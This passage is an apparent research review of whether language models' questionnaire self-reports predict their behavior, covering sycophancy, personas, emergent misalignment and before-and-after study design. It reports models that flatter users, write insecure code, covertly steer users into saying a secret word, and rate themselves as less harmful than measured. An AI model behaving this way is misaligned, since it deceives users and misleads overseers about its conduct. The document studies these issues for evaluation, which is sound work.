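*Mind the Value-Action Gap* (Shen, Clark and Mitra, 2025) tested seven models on 56 values from Schwartz's theory in 132 settings, each pairing one of 12 countries with one of 11 topics, such as work, health or religion. In one task, the model rated its agreement with a value. In the other, it chose between an action that expressed the value and one that went against it. A language model wrote the 14,784 actions, and the researchers averaged the answers to eight prompts for each task.

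The stated value and the chosen action disagreed in 14% to 19% of cases, depending on the model. The paper's main measure, the F1 score, makes the differences between models look larger. It is

F1 = 2 × both rejected / (2 × both rejected + mismatches)

where "both rejected" is the number of cases in which the model rejected the value and also chose the action against it. The formula leaves out the cases in which the model accepted both, which are the most common.

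GPT-4o-mini had the highest F1 score, at 0.56, and GPT-3.5 the lowest, at 0.18, though their mismatch rates were similar, at 15% and 19%. GPT-3.5 scored low because it hardly ever chose an action that went against a value. In 1,385 of its 1,421 mismatches, it rejected the value but chose the action that expressed it. When Claude Sonnet 4's answers and actions didn't match, it had usually endorsed the value but chosen the action against it (903 of 1,106 mismatches).

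Models accept most values and most actions, so a match rate above 80% is less impressive than it would be if matches were rare by chance. If a model accepted 80% of the values and, independently, 80% of the actions, the two would match 68% of the time.

Some mismatches may come from the actions themselves. People from the relevant cultures checked a sample of the actions for Shen and colleagues and judged 88% correct. In one mismatch about working in India, a model rejected "social power" but chose to make decisions for a team, delegate tasks and enforce deadlines. A competent manager might do all of this without wanting to dominate people.

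Later studies used more realistic material and still found a gap. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), ten models responded to 3,000 real-world dilemmas, and the values they declared matched the values behind their decisions only to a limited extent. The same was true of the 47 people in the study, so the gap is not unique to models. The models' decisions were also nearly identical, with correlations of at least 0.99 between every pair, which leaves little difference between models for a questionnaire to predict.

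*Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (2026) had models write dialogue for 4,941 scenarios instead of choosing an action. The dialogue often did not match the models' stated values, even when they reasoned explicitly first. Checking and rewriting the finished dialogue improved the match more reliably than intervening in the reasoning.

Taubenfeld and colleagues found a similar problem when they compared 25 models. A model's self-rating often did not predict how its recommendations ranked against those of the other models, even though the scenarios came directly from the questionnaire statements.

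### Replies to real queries

For a measure closer to ordinary use, Song and colleagues used Value Portrait, a dataset of 104 real queries from chatbot conversations, Reddit and the advice column Dear Abby, with five possible replies to each. The dataset's creators had 681 people rate how similar the replies were to their own thinking and fill in short value and Big Five questionnaires. They labeled a reply "power", for example, if its similarity ratings had a correlation of at least .30 with how much the raters cared about power.

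The tested models did not choose among the five replies. Song and colleagues instead calculated how likely each of eight open models was to write each reply to the query. The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, which is a tiny number, so they added up the logarithms instead. The score for a value or trait c is

score(c) = average over queries of (average log probability of the replies labeled c)

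Suppose one query has two replies labeled "benevolence", with log probabilities of -120 and -140, and another query has one, with a log probability of -170. The averages for the two queries are -130 and -170, so the benevolence score is the average of those, -150. Averaging within each query first keeps a query with several benevolent replies from counting more than the others. A score closer to zero means the model is more likely to write such replies.

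The researchers ranked the ten values and the five traits by these scores and compared the rankings with those from questionnaires. The table shows the rank correlations.

| Comparison | Ten values | Big Five |
|---|---|---|
| Long questionnaire and short questionnaire | 0.74 | 0.77 |
| Long questionnaire and reply probabilities | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| Short questionnaire and reply probabilities | 0.28 | 0.11 |
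| Long questionnaire and reply probabilities, adjusted for length | -0.04 | 0.17 |

The long questionnaires (PVQ-40 and BFI-44) and the short ones (PVQ-21 and BFI-10) agreed with each other much better than either agreed with the models' replies to users. The correlation between the long questionnaires and the replies varied widely across models. It was about 0.7 on both values and traits for Qwen 2.5 72B, but -0.50 on traits for two other models. Results for single models mean little, though, because with only five traits, swapping two neighbors in the ranking lowers a perfect correlation to 0.9.

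The last row of the table adjusts for reply length, because longer replies usually have lower log probabilities just from having more tokens. When Song and colleagues divided each reply's log probability by its number of tokens, the agreement on values disappeared. The gap between questionnaires and replies remains under both scoring methods, but its size differs.

Another weakness is that the scores for different values come from different queries. If the replies labeled "benevolence" happen to belong to queries with predictable answers, benevolence will rank high in every model, whatever the model's tendencies. It did rank first in seven of the eight models. Comparing each reply only with the other four replies to the same query would avoid this problem.

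The link between questionnaire answers and any one reply seems to be weak in people too, which suggests caution about how strong a match to expect from models. People's answers predicted which replies they identified with, even when their data had not gone into the labels, but the partial correlations were only .06 for values and .03 for traits. These figures are not directly comparable with the models' results because they concern single ratings, which are much noisier than a whole profile.

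A fixed set of replies may also include few that a model would actually write. To check this, the researchers had each model write ten replies to every query, then ranked these and the five fixed replies by likelihood. The most likely fixed reply had a median rank of 4 out of 15 across all models, but 11 for both Gemma models. So for at least half of the queries, all ten of a Gemma model's own replies were more likely than any of the fixed ones. In such cases, the score reflects a model's preferences among replies it would rarely give. Song and colleagues describe their method as falling between questionnaires and free writing.

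### Questions that reveal what they measure

Models may describe themselves consistently because it is obvious what the questions measure. One BFI item is about having a forgiving nature, and "forgiving" points to agreeableness. A Value Portrait item also labeled agreeableness is about whether to bring a girlfriend to a weekly cinema outing with a friend, and its wording doesn't name the trait.

Song and colleagues asked seven models whether each item measured a particular value or trait. The average F1 score, which penalizes both missed and mistaken identifications, ranged from .69 to .83 on the four questionnaires but was only .09 on Value Portrait. The comparison is somewhat unfair because the Value Portrait labels come from correlations in people's ratings, and a person might not guess them either.

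The models were also more consistent on the long questionnaires, where the value or trait an item measured explained about half of the variation in a model's answers. On the Value Portrait replies, it explained no more than random labels would.

To test whether the wording was responsible, the researchers rewrote all 84 items of the PVQ-40 and BFI-44 to give fewer clues about what they measured. For example, an item about being talkative became one about keeping a conversation going after others have run out of things to say. On the BFI-44, the share of variation that the traits explained fell from 49% to 24%. On the PVQ-40, it fell from 53% to 43%, a drop that could be due to chance. Agreement with the reply probabilities rose from 0.26 to 0.46 for traits and from 0.31 to 0.42 for values.

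This is good evidence that obvious wording makes models look more consistent, at least on the BFI-44. But the rewritten items are also more specific. One item about order and cleanliness now describes someone who labels every jar in the kitchen, and a person can like a tidy home without doing that. More specific items could make anyone's answers less consistent, so it would help to know how people answer them.

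Obvious items may also make persona prompts look more effective than they are. Song and colleagues gave seven models eight demographic personas, such as a man, a woman, a young person or a right-wing voter. They compared the changes in each model's values with differences between the same groups in the European Social Survey, using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two patterns of change match, 0 when they are unrelated and -1 when they are opposite.

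The average similarity was 0.60 on the PVQ-40 and -0.03 on the reply probabilities. Across the eight personas and ten values, the questionnaire scores moved in the human direction in 62 of 80 cases and the reply scores in 40, the number expected by chance. The personas did affect the replies, but not in the way the human data would suggest. The questionnaire shifts were also more than three times as large as the human differences, relative to the spread of values in each profile. A model playing a person over 80 therefore exaggerated that age group's values on the questionnaire, while its likely replies to real queries barely resembled the human pattern.

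### A questionnaire about chatbot behavior

Human traits may be a poor way to describe how chatbots differ. A model might be unable to report accurately how extraverted it is but still report accurately that it adds too many disclaimers. Contreras tested this possibility with the new items about chatbot behavior, such as offering help that nobody asked for.

A factor analysis of 25 models' answers to 240 of these items produced five tendencies, and 100 of the items measure them. To see how the models behaved, Contreras wrote 20 everyday prompts, four for each tendency, and collected five replies to each prompt from every model, 2,500 in all. Then 151 people rated 300 of the replies on all five tendencies, which gave each model a median of 37 ratings. Three judge models rated the full set, except that none rated replies from its own developer's models.

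| Tendency | What a high scorer claims to do | Self-report and people | Self-report and judge models | People and judge models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | adapt to the user and engage | .18 | .53 | .59 |
| Deference | stay within the request and withhold judgment | -.10 | .14 | .25 |
| Guardedness | refuse ambiguous requests | -.14 | -.11 | .63 |
| Boldness | give original, confident opinions | .10 | -.11 | .55 |
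| Verbosity | add disclaimers, introductions and offers | .40 | .20 | .53 |
| Average | | .09 | .13 | .51 |

Ratings of the models' behavior by people and by judge models broadly agreed, but the models' descriptions of themselves predicted that behavior poorly. Llama 4 Maverick's answers placed it slightly below average in guardedness, while people rated it almost two standard deviations above average. Claude Opus 4.6's answers placed it two standard deviations below average, while people rated it slightly above.

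Noisy ratings could produce low correlations even if self-reports were accurate. A standard correction estimates what the correlation would be without this noise:

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of self-reports × reliability of ratings)

For guardedness, the self-reports had a reliability of about .98 and the human ratings .62, so correcting for unreliability only changes the correlation from -.14 to -.18. For verbosity, the ratings had a reliability of .31, and the correction raises the correlation from .40 to .71. The other three corrected correlations are between -.18 and .26. Noise in the ratings can therefore explain much of the low correlation for verbosity, but not for the other tendencies.

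With only 25 models, the correlation for each tendency is very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for verbosity runs from -.18 to .70, so even this exception could be due to chance. Contreras estimates that confirming a true correlation of .40 would take about 50 models. The average correlation across the five tendencies has a narrower interval, from -.07 to .18, which makes a strong overall link unlikely.

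The choice of prompts also matters, because most of the ratings for each tendency come from prompts aimed at a different one. On the four prompts that invited caution, the correlation for guardedness was .35 instead of -.14. For responsiveness, it fell from .18 to -.42. These figures rest on only six to nine ratings per model, so they may be mostly noise. Still, a test with more prompts that invite caution might show that models describe their caution more accurately than the main result suggests.

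Simple counts do not depend on noisy raters. Models with higher self-reported verbosity did not reliably write more words (r = .12), though they offered to continue slightly more often (r = .35). These self-reports may therefore reflect unrequested extras more than length.

The judge models relied heavily on length, and their verbosity ratings correlated with word count at .87, compared with .44 for people's ratings. Their responsiveness ratings also correlated more strongly with the models' self-reports (.53) than people's ratings did (.18). This difference was statistically significant (p = .04), but it would not be after correcting for the five tendencies Contreras tested. An earlier version of the paper reported stronger evidence, but it scored some items in the wrong direction. Correcting the mistake also removed a positive result for guardedness.

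Response length, formatting and exclamation marks did not explain the match between self-reports and judge models. Language models may have learned a common idea of what a helpful assistant sounds like, which affects both how they describe themselves and how they rate others. A researcher who checked the self-reports on responsiveness only against judge models would have thought them fairly accurate.

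### When self-reports do predict behavior

Models' self-reports have predicted their behavior better when the questions closely matched the task. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (2026), a fine-grained questionnaire given in the same session as the behavioral tasks predicted models' behavior about as well as people's stated intentions predict human behavior. Its link to behavior was roughly ten times as strong as that of a Big Five questionnaire under the same conditions.

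Giving the questionnaire and the tasks in the same session could inflate this result, because the model can act in line with its earlier answers. When the researchers used separate sessions, the link for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) disappeared. Two other links stayed almost unchanged, one for how well the model's honesty was calibrated and an inverse one for a test of implicit associations. Copying earlier answers cannot explain these two links, so some self-reports do contain information about behavior.

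Contreras also asked about particular chatbot behaviors and found little connection between the models' answers and their behavior for most of them, so writing more specific questions is not enough by itself. A questionnaire that predicts honesty may not predict sycophancy, so a developer who wants to rely on a self-report would need to check it against the specific behavior in a separate conversation.

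## When a model's answers shift, does its behavior shift too?

Contreras compared 25 models and found that their self-reports hardly predicted how they behaved. A before-and-after comparison instead follows one model through an intervention. A questionnaire can be bad at ranking models but still detect a change within each of them, or the reverse. The table shows invented results for two models before and after training that made both more sycophantic. Each model rated its own sycophancy from 1 to 5 on two scales.

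| Model | Gives in to the user | Self-rating on scale X | Self-rating on scale Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40%, then 60% | 2.0, then 3.0 | 4.0, then 4.0 |
| B | 20%, then 40% | 4.0, then 5.0 | 2.0, then 2.0 |

Scale X puts the models in the wrong order, but both scores rise by a point after training. Scale Y puts them in the right order and doesn't move at all. Results like those on scale X can arise if each model has its own habit of rating itself high or low. If a is the scale's sensitivity and c is a constant for each model, then

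score = a × behavior + c

change in score = a × change in behavior

The constant cancels out in the comparison, as long as the intervention doesn't change it. A model can produce results like those on scale Y by repeating a description of itself that the training did not update.

*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* reports that differences between models' self-reports went along with differences in their behavior, so self-reports could help a developer choose a model. Within a single model, the link depended on the task. Comparing models therefore can't settle whether a shift in one model's score means its behavior has shifted.

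### Self-reports and behavior within one model

Han and colleagues used only questionnaires to compare base and instruct models, but they also tested behavior in 12 instruct models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They gave these models the Big Five and self-regulation questionnaires and tasks adapted from psychology experiments.

| Behavior | What the model does | What the score measures |
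|---|---|---|
| Risk-taking | Decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, when good cards earn points and bad cards lose them | Number of cards |
| Implicit bias | Matches words for two social groups, such as typical names, with attributes such as "good" and "bad" | How strongly it links one group with one kind of attribute |
| Honesty | Answers factual questions, half of them involving invented things, and rates its confidence twice | Whether confidence matches accuracy, and whether the two ratings agree |
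| Sycophancy | Judges a moral dilemma, then judges it again after a user takes the opposite side | Whether it switches to the user's view |

The researchers tested whether each trait score predicted each behavior. About 24% of these associations were statistically significant, compared with the roughly 5% expected if self-reports were unrelated to behavior, so some of the links are probably real. But only 52% of the significant associations ran in the direction expected from human studies, and guessing would get half of them right, so the direction couldn't be reliably predicted from the trait's name.

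A few large models did better. Across all associations, significant or not, 82% ran in the expected direction for Qwen3 235B, 68% for GPT-4o and 64% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Only Qwen's result was clearly above chance.

This was a hard test for the questionnaires because nobody had changed the models. One model's answers varied only with the system prompt, the temperature and random sampling, so the within-model test compared small fluctuations in self-reports with small fluctuations in behavior. Even in people, broad traits rarely correlate above .20 with any particular behavior. In 27 runs of one model, a true correlation of .20 would reach significance only about one time in six. The weak results are therefore limited evidence about an intervention that moves a trait score by two points.

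### Agreeable personas and sycophancy

Han and colleagues also gave models a persona prompt describing an agreeable character. They used logistic regression to predict from a model's scores whether it had the persona prompt or a default system prompt. The coefficient was 3.95 for self-rated agreeableness and 0.03 for sycophancy.

As in the comparison of base and instruct models, these coefficients describe odds, not points on a questionnaire. An increase of one standard deviation in self-rated agreeableness multiplied the odds of the persona by about 52, while the same increase in sycophancy multiplied them by only about 1.03. The model's self-rating was therefore nearly enough to identify the persona, but its tendency to side with the user was almost no help.

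Across three wordings of the persona, the coefficient for sycophancy ranged from -0.05 to 0.32 and was significant for at least one wording. Even 0.32 multiplies the odds by only about 1.4. A persona with strong self-control likewise raised self-rated self-regulation but had no significant effect on risk-taking.

Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026), in *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, found a much closer link between agreeableness and sycophancy. They wrote 275 characters, ranging from confrontational critics to accommodating mediators, for 13 small open models to play. Each model rated how well 40 agreeableness items described each character. It then replied in character to 4,950 messages in which a user gave an opinion and asked for agreement. In nine of the models, more agreeable characters sided with the user more often, with correlations from .22 to .87. In GPT-OSS 20B, more agreeable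 characters sided with the user less often, with a correlation of -.48.

The two studies made different comparisons, which may explain why their results seem to conflict. Shah and colleagues compared characters with one another, whereas Han and colleagues compared a persona with no persona. In all nine models with a positive correlation, the average character was less sycophantic than the same model without a character. Llama 3.1 8B had the highest correlation, yet its sycophancy score fell from 0.36 without a character to an average of 0.05 with one. Playing almost any character seems to have made it more likely to disagree.

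An agreeable persona could therefore raise a model's agreeableness score while lowering its sycophancy, even though more agreeable personas tend to be more sycophantic than less agreeable ones. Part of the drop in sycophancy could come from the scoring, because the program classified replies by keywords and may have missed agreement that a persona phrased unusually.

A persona can strongly change a model's behavior if it describes that behavior. Okada, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?*, gave Llama 3.3 70B personas that stated an attitude to risk and an intention to seek or avoid it. In a foraging game, the model chose among nine numbered locations, with more food and a greater chance of attack by a predator at higher numbers. Its average choice was 3.1 with a cautious persona, 4.5 with a neutral one and 7.2 with a risk-seeking one, compared with 4.3 without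 a persona. Predators caught the cautious version in about 15% of rounds and the risk-seeking version in 58%.

Such a persona is close to an order to take risks, so it is not surprising that the model took them. "You are an agreeable character" is a much less direct instruction to give way on a moral dilemma, and a model playing that character might have good reason not to, since many kind people hold on to their moral views. The demographic personas that Song and colleagues tested also left the model to work out what the character would do. Those personas changed questionnaire answers much more than likely replies to users.

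### Asking about one specific behavior

In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues re-examined their group's earlier negative results. They suspected that the Big Five was the wrong instrument, because an item about being a cautious person covers every situation in life and the card task is only one.

They replaced it with items based on the Theory of Planned Behavior, which psychologists use to predict particular actions. According to the theory, people's behavior follows from their intentions, and their intentions depend on three things:

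- their attitude, or how good an idea they think the action is
- the subjective norm, or what they feel other people expect
- perceived behavioral control, or how far they feel able to do it

Each item specifies an action, its target, its context and its time. One item for the card task measures the intention to flip cards carefully when making risky decisions in the game. In people, intentions measured this way correlate with behavior at about .47.

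Eleven models answered such items and did the four kinds of task under 27 combinations of system prompt, temperature and random seed. The researchers also wrote two questionnaires per task about contrasting policies, such as avoiding losses and seeking gains, which gave about 54 pairs of self-report and behavior for each model. The models did everything twice, once with the questionnaire and the task in the same conversation and once with them in separate conversations.

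The first two columns of numbers in the table are correlations between self-report and behavior. The self-report measure is attitude for the honesty task and intention for the other tasks. The last column is the correlation between a model's behavior when the questionnaire is in the conversation and its behavior when it isn't.

| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Behavior with and without the questionnaire |
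|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | .67 | .53 | .45 |
| Sycophancy | .47 | -.07 | -.02 |
| Risk-taking | .22 | .12 | .41 |
| Implicit bias | -.59 | -.66 | .98 |

In the same conversation, the average for honesty, sycophancy and risk-taking was .40, while the best Big Five trait for each of these tasks reached only .06 or .07. Across all four tasks, 3 of 88 combinations of model, task and trait were significant, fewer than the roughly four expected by chance.

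For implicit bias, however, the more strongly a model stated an intention to avoid bias, the more stereotyped its associations were. The pattern was strongest in the two Claude models, at about -.96. Psychologists sometimes find the same pattern in people who try hard to suppress a bias. Kocielnik and colleagues suggest that safety training may have changed what models state about bias more than it changed their associations. If an intervention made a model state a stronger intention to avoid bias, this result would give no reason to expect less stereotyping.

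Honesty is the clearest case of a link between answers and behavior that persisted in separate conversations, but the researchers treat it as provisional. The two honesty questionnaires did not describe exact opposites, so the researchers could not run one of their checks. The link also varied widely between models, which the averages do not show. Only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B kept a clearly positive link overall when the conversations were separate. The link for Qwen3 235B, which had done best in the group's earlier study, fell from .72 to -.14.

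### How a questionnaire changes the behavior that follows

A questionnaire can influence how a model handles a later task in the same conversation. Kocielnik and colleagues found that models asked only to evaluate a policy, such as deferring to others when unsure, tended to adopt it, although no prompt told them to be consistent.

The sycophancy results suggest this kind of priming. Models described themselves similarly in the two settings, with a correlation of .59, so changes in self-reports do not explain why the link disappeared. Instead, their behavior changed when the questionnaire was removed. For Qwen3 235B, the correlation between its sycophancy in the two settings was -.96, almost a perfect reversal. On the implicit bias task, by contrast, the questionnaire hardly affected any model's behavior.

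In a before-and-after comparison, priming can make a change in self-description look like a change in behavior. For example, fine-tuning might raise a model's stated intention to defer from 2 to 4 and change nothing else. If the task comes straight after the questionnaire, the original model might give in to 20% of users and the fine-tuned one to 50%, because each continues from its own answers. Without the questionnaire, both might give in to 30%. A researcher who ran the questionnaire and task in one conversation would correctly report that behavior had changed with the score there, but the result wouldn't carry over to ordinary use, where conversations don't usually start with a questionnaire.

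The group also tested whether personas would restore the link between self-reports and behavior in separate conversations, using 30 varied character descriptions in place of the different sampling settings. Self-reports became more consistent between conversations in 75% of the combinations of model and task, but their link to behavior barely improved. The correlation rose from -.07 to .09 for sycophancy and fell from .53 to .38 for honesty, and no model that had lost its overall link regained it.

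The researchers picked the characters for variety, and a character's job or home town may have little to do with flipping cards. Personas aimed at the tested behaviors might have done better, as in the foraging game. Still, the result shows that a self-report can become more stable without becoming a better guide to what the model does.

### Models that describe what they have learned

Some fine-tuned models correctly describe their new behavior even though their training data never described it. In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley and colleagues (2025) trained a model on examples of choosing risky gambles over safer rewards, without any statement that the model liked risk. When asked about itself, the model reported being risk-seeking. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) recounts that another model, trained on code with security flaws, could state "The code I write is insecure".

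Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, reproduced the effect in open models. When asked questions such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?", the models gave answers that matched their training 100% of the time for risky choices and 82% to 85% of the time for insecure code. The third behavior the model had learned was to steer a conversation so that the user would say a secret word without realizing it was a game. It revealed the word in 56% to 72% of its answers to questions about what it wanted the user to say.

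The fine-tuning needed very little capacity. It trained only adapters, which are small sets of extra weights, and left the original weights fixed. The smallest possible adapter, on a single layer, did about as well on risk and code as a much larger one spread across every layer. Adding one steering direction to the original model also reproduced most of the self-descriptions.

The directions for risky choices and insecure code were nearly at right angles. Steering with the risk direction produced correct answers about insecure code only roughly 20% of the time. Training therefore seems to have given the models a separate self-description for each behavior rather than a general ability to examine themselves.

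A simple mechanism could make a model's answers and behavior shift together. If training adds a direction that favors risk, that direction can make the model more likely to choose a risky gamble in one prompt and to write the word "risk" in another. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) describes a minimal version of this idea. After researchers trained Qwen3-8B to begin its replies with randomly chosen words, it got better at answering what its first word would be, even though the training data did not include that question. The researchers made the question easier by allowing only 50 possible answers.

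Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, tested whether models could report something more precise than a broad tendency. They invented 100 characters, each of whom chose between two options of one kind, such as two condos. Every character had a random weight from -100 to +100 for each of five attributes, and chose the option with the higher value:

value = w1 × attribute 1 + w2 × attribute 2 + ... + w5 × attribute 5

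A character with a weight of +60 for floor space and -40 for ceiling height would prefer large condos with low ceilings. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini on 50 choices by each character, without including the weights in the training data.

Both models learned to choose much as the characters did. The researchers then asked them, in new conversations, how heavily they were weighing each attribute. The reported weights correlated with the weights behind their choices at .54 for GPT-4o and .50 for GPT-4o mini. Without the fine-tuning, the models' answers had correlations of .10 and -.01 with those weights. Because the weights were random, the models could not have guessed them from what most buyers want. Training the models to report the weights of half the characters raised the correlation for the other half to about .75, so the models had learned more about the weights than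 they first reported.

This is strong evidence that training on choices alone can shift a self-report in the right direction and by roughly the right amount. But the prompts had the models imagine being a particular character, such as Macbeth shopping for a condo, so the models may have learned facts about 100 fictional shoppers rather than about themselves.

Accurate answers don't have to come from introspection. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) point out that a simple rule could trigger a report that a model's activations had been altered whenever a number passed a threshold, without representing anything about the model's own state. They also note that the reported weights could come from stored knowledge rather than from observing the decision as it happens. For someone comparing questionnaire scores, the mechanism matters less than whether the answers change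 along with the behavior.

### Which conditions separate the cases?

One difference is the type of intervention. Betley and colleagues trained the behavior, and the model's self-description changed too. A persona prompt acts on the self-description directly, since telling a model it is agreeable nearly answers an item about agreeableness. Training on dark triad questionnaires is closer to a persona prompt in this respect, but it also changed the models' answers to moral dilemmas and deception tasks.

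Training a model to behave differently doesn't guarantee that its answers and behavior will shift by the same amount. Across 15 original, misaligned and corrected versions of GPT-4.1 and its smaller variants, Vaugrante and colleagues found a rank correlation of .79 between self-rated and measured harmfulness. Self-ratings matched behavior less well after the corrective training. In the models trained on wrong trivia, the average self-rating for harm fell from 0.62 to 0.14, which would suggest that the problem was nearly gone. Measured harmfulness fell only from 0.71 to 0.43, still well above the original models' level of about 0.07.

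The gap came mainly from the two smaller models. The scoring may also explain part of it. The harmfulness test used the worst of ten replies to each question, so a model that is harmless most of the time could fairly rate itself as mostly harmless and still score badly. Even so, a developer relying on the self-ratings would have thought the repair more complete than it was. Weckauff and colleagues found a similar problem in models that had no corrective training, which described themselves as aligned but still gave harmful answers.

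Results also depend on how much of the answer the question reveals. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 models to have particular behaviors, then asked them general questions, such as whether they had any unusual characteristics. The models named the trained behavior less than 10% of the time, regardless of size. "Do you write secure or insecure code?" is far easier because it includes the right answer as one of two options, but a researcher would only know to ask it if they already suspected insecure code.

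Shenoy and colleagues got better answers to general questions by training an adapter on many models with known behaviors. When added to a new model, the adapter made that model describe what it had learned. On behaviors the adapter had not seen, the success rate rose from 38% in the smallest Qwen3 model to 77% in the 14-billion-parameter one. So models often contain usable information about their training that they don't give when asked. But when *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) tested such an adapter on eight fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-14B, including a control with no hidden behavior, the adapter's reporting rate ranged from 100% to zero.

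The third difference is where the behavior comes from. Self-reports are most likely to match behavior that training fixed in the weights and that appears in most conversations, like a taste for risky gambles. They predict behavior poorly when it depends on the details of the situation. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked 12 models to predict how often they would misbehave or make mistakes in different situations across nine evaluations. In one evaluation, each model estimated how often it would abandon a correct answer under pressure in each subject.

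The average correlation between predicted and actual rates was .04. It rose to .24 when the model could read the exact test questions, but asking how "capable AI agents in general" would behave worked just as well, at .28. Other models' predictions about themselves correlated even more strongly with the model's actual rates, at .35. The answers seem to draw on a general picture of AI assistants, which most models share. Fine-tuning one model might not change that picture, so the model's behavior could change while its questionnaire score stayed the same.

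Asking models about "you" rather than about AI agents in general mainly made their answers more flattering. On evaluations where a high rate is harmful, they predicted rates about 15 percentage points lower for themselves. An intervention that strengthened this tendency would make a model describe itself more favorably without making it behave better.

Blandfort and Pawar also tried to train self-knowledge directly, by fine-tuning four models on records of their own measured behavior. The models learned to predict the behavior covered by the training but improved little at predicting other behaviors. The fine-tuning changed how the models behaved, though, so their new self-descriptions partly described their behavior before fine-tuning.

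## How should a before-and-after comparison be run?

A sound comparison needs at least three models: the original, the one with the intervention, and a control with a similar intervention that should not affect the trait. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, comes closest to a complete template. Kaplan fine-tuned two small open models on 6,000 medical questions, varying the share of harmful answers from none to all, then asked the models what they would do in various situations and had another model grade the replies. Most of this method carries over to personality questionnaires, although Kaplan did not use them.

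### Choose the traits and directions first

Before collecting data, researchers should write down which traits they expect to change, in which direction, and how large a change would matter. With eight traits that can each rise or fall, chance alone will often produce a change that looks like a finding.

Kaplan's preliminary run covered seven kinds of behavior. The overall score did not change, but two of the seven shifted clearly, so Kaplan wrote new questions for those two and tested again. The score for self-interest, meaning whether a model declines resources or influence that its task doesn't require, fell by about 18 percentage points in the first run and 12 in the second. A trait that researchers pick because it shifted a lot will usually shift less when they retest it, since luck probably contributed to the first result.

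Fixing the direction in advance also gives a clear chance level. Debevc and colleagues took the libertarian-left direction from earlier work and counted how many of a model's answers pointed that way. A model whose answers didn't depend on the propositions would score 50%. If they had picked whichever direction got more answers, the share could never have fallen below half, and even random answers would have seemed to show a political lean.

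### Test every model the same way

The researcher should draw one sample of configurations, each a combination of wording, option order, answer labels and system prompt, and give that sample to every model. The score under each configuration can then be compared with the other model's score under the same one. If the two models' scores have standard deviations s1 and s2 across configurations, and a correlation of r, then

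standard deviation of the differences = √(s1² + s2² - 2 × r × s1 × s2)

Suppose both models are tested on the same configurations and each model's scores have a standard deviation of 0.5. Suppose also that the two sets of scores have a correlation of .82, because a wording that raises one model's score tends to raise the other's. The differences between the paired scores then have a standard deviation of 0.30. If each model were tested on a separate sample of configurations, the correlation would be zero and the standard deviation would be 0.71. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends comparing models question by question for this reason, and advises against changing the temperature just to reduce noise.

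Paraphrases of one question do not count as separate evidence. Kaplan wrote 30 questions on self-interest and used six versions of each, but the similarity of the answers within each set multiplied the variance of a comparison by up to three. Kaplan therefore treated each question, not each version, as the independent unit. Scores for the same unmodified model also varied by up to about three percentage points between servers, so it is safest to run all the models on the same server.

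Half the items for each trait should be reverse-keyed, so that a tendency to agree cancels out. This doesn't correct for a tendency to pick extreme answers, so researchers should also report how often each model picks the ends of the scale. In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) had three versions of GPT-4o answer the BFI-44 while playing 100 different characters. The original model answered 1 or 5 29.8% of the time, compared with 27.1% for a version trained on secure code and 60.4% for a version trained on insecure code.

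Costa and Vicente also checked whether the models could still follow the answer format. They gave each version a table matching letters to numbers and asked for the number for one letter, with the same reply instructions as in their main questionnaire. All three versions answered correctly all 300 times. This rules out a general failure to follow the format, but not a tendency to agree, because the task has no statements to agree with.

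Refusals, broken text and unfinished replies should be counted separately for each model and trait. Kaplan's Qwen model almost never ran out of tokens before fine-tuning, but after training on correct medical advice, it ran out at least once on 30% of the questions. Dropping incomplete tests, as Kamal and colleagues did, can leave the two models with different sets of results. A simple check is to compute the average twice, filling the gaps first with the lowest possible answer and then with the highest. If 10% of the answers on a five-point scale are missing, the two averages will be 0.4 points apart, which is larger than many reported shifts.

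### Add a neutral control

Fine-tuning can change a score regardless of what the data contains. Training on neutral text, for example, moved models' PCT scores. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that some measures, such as how often a model makes up facts, rise after any fine-tuning. The paper therefore subtracts the scores of a model trained on secure code to isolate the effect of harmful data. In Kaplan's study, training Llama on correct medical advice made it refuse 19 percentage points fewer harmful requests. Someone who compared only the original Llama and the version trained on harmful advice would have attributed this drop to the harmful advice.

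The best control matches the intervention in everything except the factor being tested. Kaplan's control learned correct answers to the same medical questions, with the same number of examples and training settings, so the remaining difference came from the harmful content or from chance. A control trained on unrelated text, such as recipes, shows whether fine-tuning on almost anything would have a similar effect. Both are worth using, because medical text might make a model more cautious even when all the advice is correct.

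Controls can also help explain changes in noise. Costa and Vicente measured how consistently a model answered when it played the same character repeatedly. Their consistency measure fell by an average of 75% after training on insecure code and by 60% after training on secure code, so most of the loss was not specific to the insecure code.

For activation steering, the control is a random direction, which should have the same strength as the trait direction and act on the same layer. Ong and colleagues used this control to check the side effects of their steering. Researchers also need to check that the text remains readable. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), only about 59% of replies were coherent when random directions were added at various strengths. A random direction that makes many replies incoherent is a poor comparison for a trait direction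 that leaves nearly all of them coherent.

The control for a persona prompt can be an irrelevant persona of similar length, such as a character who collects stamps. Playing any character may change a model's answers, so comparing an agreeable character with no character mixes the effect of agreeableness with the effect of playing a character.

It also helps to include a version of the model that ought to score differently, such as one prompted to play a disagreeable character. If that version's agreeableness score doesn't fall, the questionnaire is unlikely to detect a subtler change in the same model.

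### Compare the change with the noise

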